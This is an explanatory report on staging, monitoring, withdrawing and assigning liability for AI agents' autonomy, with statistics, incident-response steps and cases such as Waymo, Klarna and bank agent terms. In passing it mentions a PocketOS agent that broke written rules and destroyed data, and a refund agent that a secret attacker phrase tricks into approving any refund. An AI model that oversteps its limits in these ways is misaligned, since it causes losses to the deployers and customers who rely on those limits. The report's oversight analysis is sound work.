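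| Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean cases needed | Time at 10,000 requests a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 9 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.5 years |

These figures assume that the cases are a random sample of the work and that the checker recognises every error.

Good agents can fail this test too. An agent that errs once in 1,000 cases has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 300. To avoid rejecting such agents, a company can use a larger sample, since one error in about 475 cases, or two in about 630, also supports a rate under 1%. But it has to choose the sample size before it starts. If it waits for 300 clean cases in a row, an agent with a 1% failure rate will pass after about 1,900 cases on average, or in less than a week.

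A track record can therefore justify autonomy where errors are frequent and mild, because the company can learn the error rate quickly and with little harm. It can't do so where errors are rare and severe, because the company would need two and a half years of checked cases to support a rate below one in 100,000, and it would almost certainly have changed the model by then.

For the worst errors, even a failure rate of one in 100,000 is far too high. The refund tool could pay out $5 million by mistake, so the company would need a failure rate below one in 50 million to keep the expected loss under $1,000 a month. Showing that would take 150 million clean cases, or 1,250 years of requests.

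Taking the recall function away from the agent avoids this problem. The company can test that limit in an afternoon, because a payment system that rejects an unauthorised command will normally reject it every time. Testers have to try every route the agent could use, but need only try each one a few times. IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions in this way before an agent goes live. The drug company MSD is installing software that enforces its policies while agents run, and will enable its highest levels of autonomy only once it is in place.

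A company can learn something about rare failures sooner by counting near misses. If the agent tries to use the recall function and the payment system blocks it, nobody loses money, but the company should still count the attempt as a failure when deciding whether to promote the agent. The company can also create rare conditions on purpose. Sure recommends test scenarios with stale data, conflicting policies and missing approvals, after which the organisation can approve, restrict, fix, reject or keep monitoring the agent. Neither method can show that severe failures are rare enough, because some come without warning and testers only create the conditions they think of.

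### Changes that make a record out of date

The rule of three assumes that future cases will resemble past ones and that the same system will handle them. A new model breaks the second assumption even if it is better on average, because it may fail on requests that the old one handled well. A new tool lets the agent make mistakes it couldn't make before. New customers may ask different questions, for example when a company that has sold only in Canada opens a shop in the UK, where buyers have different rights.

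IMDA recommends deciding in advance which changes trigger a review, such as model updates, modified tools, a changed business context, worsening performance and new regulations. It says minor changes, such as refined instructions, could get a lighter review, while a new model or a change in autonomy might need a full one.

It is risky to assume that a change in wording is minor. Adding one sentence about scope greatly improved the permission checkers that Yang and colleagues tested, so deleting or rewording a sentence could weaken a checker just as much.

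A practical solution is to save a few thousand past requests with their correct decisions and run every new version on them before it goes live. The test takes hours instead of weeks. The saved set becomes less useful if developers keep adjusting the agent until it passes, so the company should add recent cases and keep some hidden from the developers. The company also has to know when the model has changed, which isn't obvious when a supplier runs it. PwC Singapore makes the team that built its report-drafting agents responsible for watching for model changes, not the people who use the reports.

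Attackers cause a different problem because they can choose requests that make the system fail. Suppose the returns agent has handled 3,000 honest requests without an error, but approves any refund when the message includes an odd phrase that no honest customer would type. A fraudster who finds the phrase can get every refund approved, and so can others if the fraudster posts it online. Evidence about this risk has to come from people who try to break the system, and total refunds still need a cap in case those people miss something.

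An agent's track record also reflects the safeguards in place at the time. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company in IMDA's collection, has employees screen messages from outsiders before they reach its public-facing agent, and expects to drop the screening as the agent becomes safer and more reliable. But a clean record under this arrangement mostly shows that the agent works in combination with the screening. Before removing the screening, the company would need to test the agent on the messages that employees had been filtering out.

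### Moving back a stage

One severe event, such as a payment outside the limits, should send an agent back to a more restricted stage immediately. For mild errors, the company needs a trigger that distinguishes a real decline from chance. If it checks 300 refunds a month and the error rate is 1%, it will find three errors a month on average. It would find seven or more in only about 3% of months, so seven is a reasonable trigger. If the error rate rose to 3%, the company would reach seven in about 80% of months. A trigger of five would react sooner, but it would also go off in about 18% of months when nothing had changed.

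It makes sense to narrow an agent's autonomy on weaker evidence than it takes to widen it, because acting too late leaves customers with wrong decisions, while narrowing it unnecessarily takes up some employees' time.

A company can also withdraw an agent's autonomy only for the work it is failing at. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has done this twice in 2026. After incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May, it restricted freeway driving and filed a software recall covering 3,871 vehicles, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. The cars took slower routes until an update was ready.

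After Waymo returned to freeways, the problem recurred when three of its cars entered an active construction closure on a Bay Area freeway. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* also mentions a viral video of a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back the cars behind them. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on freeways. The DMV called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard and said they had continued despite the earlier restriction and fixes, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026).

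Waymo then paused freeway rides elsewhere too. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). Rides on city streets continued. On freeways, Waymo went back a stage instead of stopping altogether. Testing with trained specialists would continue there, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026).

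Waymo's overall record is good. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million driverless miles, in which the cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. But an average over so many miles can hide a weakness in an unusual place. If one mile in 10,000 passed through a freeway work zone, the study would include only 5,000 such miles. Even if the cars had no failures in those miles, their true failure rate there could still be about one every 1,700 miles.

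The DMV didn't wait for someone to get hurt. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that, by Waymo's account, the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Cars driving into places where people are working are a clear warning, and waiting for a crash would have risked the workers' lives.

The restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Since the fixes in May didn't prevent more incursions, the evidence this time should come from work zones, such as staged closures or drives with a specialist in the car. More incident-free miles on open freeway would add very little. A draft rule from the California DMV (2025) applies the same principle to new permits by requiring companies to do some test driving in the conditions where they intend to operate. Similarly, a company whose refund agent keeps mishandling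 gift refunds can stop it from handling those, let it continue with other refunds, and require a clean record on gift refunds before restoring that permission.

### Earned trust or drift

Many people widen an agent's autonomy without formal stages. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, Claude Code users with about 750 sessions of experience let it run without manual approval about twice as often as new users did, and they also interrupted it more often.

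Claude Code's longest turns also got longer. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because many new users joined and people returned from holiday projects to more limited work tasks. A typical turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout.

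Anthropic interprets most of this as earned trust. When its own staff used Claude Code, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The company concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

The same figures could reflect drift, in which people stop checking because nothing has gone wrong lately. The longest turns grew smoothly, without jumping when a new model came out. Anthropic attributes this partly to users building trust, but users merely getting used to the tool would produce the same smooth rise. If users had been responding to evidence that a particular model was better, some jumps would be likely.

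The comparison between new and experienced users has another weakness. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have been comfortable with automation from the start, and people who had a bad accident may have quit before reaching 750. Some users may also have disliked the default setting, which then required them to approve every action.

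The rise in interruptions is the best evidence against drift, because people who had stopped watching wouldn't interrupt more. But it doesn't show how much harm the interruptions prevented. People most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input.

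Each explanation is probably true of some users. To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure whether users checked the agent's work before giving it more freedom, and whether harmful errors became more common afterwards. Anthropic also points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run and test it. In law or medicine, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it, a long period without visible errors is weaker evidence that the agent is reliable.

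A company can use its records to tell whether it gave an agent a permission because of evidence or because people got tired of approving the requests. For each permission, a manager should be able to say when the company granted it, who decided, and what evidence they had. If the only reason was that people got tired, the company should require approval again until it has checked a sample of the requests.

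### What companies have reported

GovTech, Singapore's technology agency, gives one of the more detailed public accounts of a staged rollout, published by IMDA. In October 2025 it gave its own developers two coding agents, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, and added Claude Code in April 2026. The first phase covered only GovTech employees, whom the agency could train, and only systems that held less sensitive data and weren't critical infrastructure. The agents couldn't use MCP servers, which connect an agent to outside tools and data.

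During that phase, GovTech built central logging and a way to connect agents to approved servers from an isolated environment, and had testers attack these controls. The second phase was just beginning when IMDA published the case. It opens the agents to developers in other government agencies, then to outside contractors. Approved servers become available one at a time, starting with the design tool Figma.

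GovTech also reduced the number of approvals by letting developers run agents in sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach on the computer, and allowing some commands there without approval. The agents gained autonomy because GovTech had limited the damage they could do, which is safer than relying on a clean record.

The account describes early problems, such as faulty network settings, but it doesn't report how many harmful actions the agents took or how many the controls blocked. Without those figures, nobody outside GovTech can judge whether the first phase went well enough to justify the second.

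Other companies in IMDA's collection mostly report savings. Dayos reports lower licensing costs and says the switch took 45 days. It says it will reconsider whether the agent can handle some of the riskiest tickets once better safeguards have been shown to work in real use, but it doesn't say what would count as proof. Cyber Sierra's agent cut the time for a security questionnaire at a large financial institution from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes, but the company doesn't say how many of the answers were wrong.

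None of IMDA's case studies includes an error rate, and none describes an agent that had to go back a stage. The companies wrote about their own systems, and those with bad experiences had little reason to volunteer. There is therefore very little outcome data on staged rollouts. The argument for staging rests on statistics and on the fact that a mistake in 400 small refunds costs less than the same mistake in 10,000, not on evidence that companies that staged their rollouts had fewer failures.

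Dayos already audits a sample of its automatic tickets every two weeks, so it could easily improve on this by publishing how many it checked and how many were wrong. If it checked 50 tickets each time, found no errors and didn't change the agent, it would have 300 clean cases after 12 weeks, enough to support an error rate under 1%.

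## Stopping a system, taking the work back and answering for the harm

A company can check samples of an agent's work to decide whether to narrow the agent's autonomy next month. But it has to stop some failures within minutes, and then repair the damage, do the agent's work some other way and settle who pays.

### The first hours

Suppose an employee at the mail-order company notices on a Saturday morning that the refund agent has been paying customers who never returned anything. It started on Thursday. The employee on duty should have the authority to stop the agent without finding a manager, because a mistaken stop costs only a few hours of slower refunds. The rest goes roughly in this order:

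1. Revoke the agent's credentials. Staff cancel its keys at the payment system and at every other service that accepts them, since an instruction to stop is only text. They also end its open sessions, because on some services an open login survives a password change. This is quick if the agent has its own account. If it shares a key with the online checkout, cancelling the key closes the shop, and people hesitate.
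2. Halt queued actions. Refunds that the agent has already approved may be waiting in another program, which will pay them whether or not the agent is running.
3. Preserve the logs. Many services delete old logs automatically, so someone has to switch that off. Someone should also copy the agent's instructions, the model version and the damaged records before anyone repairs them, because repairs can destroy the evidence.
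4. Restore the data. Going back to Wednesday's backup would erase every genuine order since then. If the logs show which changes the agent made, staff can reverse only those. Otherwise they have to rebuild the missing days by hand, as PocketOS did with its bookings.
5. Tell those affected. The first message can go out before anyone knows the cause, as long as it explains what customers need to do and how to reach a person. Under EU law, a company usually has 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator, and accidentally deleting customer records can count as one.
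6. Find the missing limit. The company works out what would have blocked Thursday's first wrong refund, installs it before restarting the agent, and checks whether its other agents have the same gap.

The fifth step should come first when customers are about to act on false information. If a travel company's chatbot has wrongly told passengers that their flight is cancelled, the company needs to correct the mistake with them before it copies any logs.

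### Why a stop button is not enough

By Saturday morning the agent has approved 1,000 wrong refunds, and they have reached different places.

| Where the refund is | Number | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| In the company's own queue | 100 | Pausing the queue |
| With the payment processor | 200 | A cancellation, if it arrives before the processor pays |
| In a customer's account | 700 | Nothing, though the company can ask for the money back |

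Shutting down the agent doesn't stop the other software that has acted on its refunds. The warehouse system has counted the goods as returned, so the shop is selling coats it doesn't have. IMDA describes arrangements in which several agents work in sequence, each using the previous one's output as its input. If the company stops only the first agent, the second keeps working on whatever it has already received. Somebody therefore needs to list in advance every system that uses the agent's output and who can pause each one.

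Stopping a system in a hurry can also make things worse. In August 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, where old code began sending unwanted orders to the stock market. According to a 2013 order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which then ran the old code too. Knight made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

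Knight's software was ordinary code, not AI, but its staff faced the same difficulty as anyone stopping an agent. They had to work out which part was failing while it was still running, and the regulator found that Knight had no procedures for this. A company can practise shutting down an agent on a test copy and time the interval between the alarm and the moment the agent's last access key stops working.

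### Who does the work afterwards

Customers keep asking for refunds after the company stops the agent. At 10,000 requests a month, about 500 arrive each working day. If an employee can handle 70 a day, the company needs seven or eight people. If it has kept only two, the backlog grows by 360 a day and reaches 3,600 after two weeks. Many of those customers will write again to ask why they are still waiting. A manager will then be tempted to restart the agent before anyone has found the fault.

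In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer calls. It said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August, before the workers had left, the bank concluded that it still needed them. It reversed the cuts and apologised, saying its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". It let the workers choose whether to keep their jobs, move to another role or leave.

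The bank's own figure gave reason for doubt. If a worker takes 40 calls a day, or 200 a week, then 2,000 calls a week are the work of 10 people, not 45. The calls may have been unusually long, or the bank may have expected the bot to improve. But a bot is likely to take the easy calls first, leaving people with the ones that take longer.

The payments company Klarna changed course on AI customer service less than headlines suggested. In February 2024 it reported that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year and said customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and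 that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again, starting with a small pilot of remote workers, so that customers could always reach a person.

Klarna did not take the work back from the assistant. In November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million. The case is therefore decent evidence that a company needs some people alongside a chatbot, but poor evidence that replacing most of them fails. All of the figures are Klarna's own, and the favorable early ones did not show the loss of quality that Siemiatkowski later described.

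### Keeping people who can still do the job

To take work back from an agent, a company needs enough employees who still know how to do it. IMDA advises companies to train staff to maintain their "tradecraft and foundational skills", and the May 2026 version of its framework treats the loss of tradecraft as a threat to business continuity. Bainbridge made a similar point about factory operators in 1983. The problem may take years to appear because experienced staff still remember the job. But new employees used to learn it on simple cases, which companies give to agents first.

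There is some evidence from medicine that using AI may weaken people's ability to work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI aid for spotting growths that can become cancerous. In examinations done without the aid, doctors found such growths 28.4% of the time in the three months before it arrived and 22.4% in the three months after. The study did not assign patients at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. If the cause was loss of skill, experienced doctors lost it within months.

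The mail-order company could have employees handle a random tenth of requests, about 50 a day, without seeing the agent's decision. This is less than one full-time employee's work, so several employees can share it and stay in practice. The company can also keep comparing the agent's decisions with the employees' decisions.

This preserves the skill but doesn't provide eight people on a Monday morning. For that, the company could train staff from other departments or arrange cover with an outside call centre. It could also have a simple script ready that refunds unopened items under $20 and leaves everything else for a person. The script would make some mistakes, but they would be small, and the company could estimate them beforehand.

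### The FTC and the "rogue" agent

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, does not accept that an agent can take the blame for what it does. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reports that Ferguson told a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026 that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He added that when AI companies had described a system as escaping human control, the audit trails later showed that the system had done what it was told.

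The PocketOS case doesn't fit that last claim well, because the agent broke written rules. But as Brinsa points out, the agent never exceeded the access its token gave it, and people had created that token. Ferguson's conclusion holds even if the description of the audit trails is too broad. It doesn't settle which people should answer for the harm, since the model's developer, the company that made the coding tool, the hosting service and PocketOS all contributed to it.

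Ferguson's remarks are not law, and his record suggests a fairly narrow view of developers' liability. As a commissioner in 2024, he opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, because he thought a company should not be liable merely for making something that others could misuse. The same day, he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving customers about what its AI could do. A vendor that exaggerates how safely its agent can work alone seems closer to DoNotPay than to Rytr.

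The FTC has since opened an investigation covering OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they gave and what limits applied. The column also describes a gap in criminal law. The main US hacking statute applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer, and a company whose agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to attack may not have had that intention. Law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that hacking laws are poorly suited to agents.

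### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties that apply before anything goes wrong, but its human oversight requirements cover only the systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that screen job applicants, score people's credit or help decide who gets public benefits.

The vendor, which the Act calls the provider, must design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override a result and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The organisation using the system, called the deployer, must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to pose a serious risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system also takes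 on the provider's duties.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety rules.

Even then, they will not cover many of the failures in the news. Coding agents and shop chatbots are not normally high-risk. A program like Robodebt's probably would not count as AI, because the Act excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. The oversight duty also concerns who the reviewers are and what they can do, but sets no minimum for how many errors they catch. Cigna's doctors had the competence and the formal authority to refuse a denial, but not the time to read the files.

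### Vendor and deployer

Most companies buy their agents, so two firms can each say the other was responsible. Brinsa separates three layers of responsibility. The developer decides how the agent behaves by default and whether it asks for confirmation. The deployer supplies the credentials and sets the limits, and the user makes the request. If a user asks for a draft reply to a complaint and the agent emails out private records, the cause may lie in all three layers.

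The two firms can divide the cost by contract. Suppose the refund agent's vendor charges $2,000 a month and caps damages at one year's fees. If the agent triggers the $5 million recall refund, the vendor owes at most $24,000 and the mail-order company bears more than 99% of the loss. The company therefore has a strong reason to remove the recall function, but the vendor has very little reason to redesign it.

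Such a contract doesn't settle what either firm owes to others. In an analysis summarised in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit warns that these agreements "do not bind consumers or regulators". Vendors can also face claims directly. A US court let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against the software company Workday on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. The court has not decided whether the tool discriminated.

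Some of the most useful contract terms for the deployer cover the first hours after a failure. They should require the vendor to hand over logs, give notice before changing the model and have someone available at weekends who can act.

### When customers bring their own agents

Customers of US banks have begun giving AI agents access to their accounts, which raises the question of who is responsible for an agent the bank did not deploy. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) summarises terms that took effect on 24 November. Under these terms, requests that arrive through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you", and the customer is responsible for managing the tool's access.

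*Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the bank's agreement, which says the bank does not review what agents do, even when an attacker has manipulated one. Customers must revoke an agent's access themselves, keep proof of it, and answer for the agent's transactions until they notify the bank. The terms also cover business banking, so a company whose bookkeeping agent pays suppliers from a Wells Fargo account has to notify the bank when it revokes the agent's credentials.

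Other banks have restricted agents directly. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase blocked outside agents that use customers' logins, PNC restricted transfers and payments by such agents, and Citi now treats their transactions as approved by the customer. Bank of America warned customers not to share their logins with AI systems. PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, said that AI developers should share responsibility for accidents.

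The banks' terms may not hold for consumers. A federal rule, Regulation E, limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers (to $50 if reported quickly), and a bank can't remove that protection by contract. The dispute is over whether an agent's mistake is "unauthorised". The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents large retail banks, compares using an agent to giving someone your card, in which case you may have to pay for purchases you didn't intend. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warned banks that they might unintentionally bear the risk of agents' errors.

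Ferguson's view of agents as tools doesn't obviously help the customer here, since a payment made with a tool looks like the customer's own payment. Customers probably have a better case when a criminal hijacks the agent, because a stranger has started the transfer. In December 2026 California was examining whether the banks' terms unfairly shift losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Businesses have less protection, because Regulation E's limits don't cover their accounts.

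### Would liability alone be enough?

If companies had to pay for all the harm their agents caused, they would have good reason to set sensible limits without a regulator telling them how, and they know their own systems best. Restrictions at banks offer some support for this argument. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Bank of America is limiting agents' access while it works out who is liable for the payments they authorise, and that it wants a person to approve money leaving an account.

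But US lenders have also told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. Blocking agents also protects the banks from that. A company worried about its own losses will choose limits that reduce them, and those may not be the limits its customers need.

Liability works best when one victim loses a lot and knows why. The rental firms that lost their bookings, for example, knew within hours whom to call. Liability works badly when many people each lose a little. Suppose a fault in the refund agent underpays 20,000 customers by $15 each in a year, or $300,000 in total. If 2% of them notice, complain and get their money, the company pays back $6,000 and keeps $294,000. Regular checks that would find the fault cost $10,000, so the company saves money by skipping them, even though it is legally liable to every underpaid customer.

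*Punitive Damages* (1998), by the economists Polinsky and Shavell, proposed correcting this by dividing the damages by the chance that the wrongdoer has to pay. Each successful customer would then receive $750 instead of $15, and the company would pay the full $300,000. Courts seldom calculate damages this way, and they would first need to know the chance of having to pay, which is 2% here. Moffatt's award against Air Canada covered only one passenger's loss, though the chatbot may have misled others.

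A class action can combine small claims, but the process is slow. The Australian government settled one over Robodebt in 2020, and in 2025, ten years after the scheme began, it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The money came from taxpayers rather than from the officials who had kept the scheme going.

Victims also have to show what caused the loss. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a screening tool usually sees even less. A duty to keep and disclose logs would make such claims more realistic, but only for people who suspect something went wrong.

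A regulator with the power to inspect records doesn't have to wait for complaints. If it checked 300 of the mail-order company's 120,000 yearly refund requests against the original orders, it would find about 50 of the underpayments.
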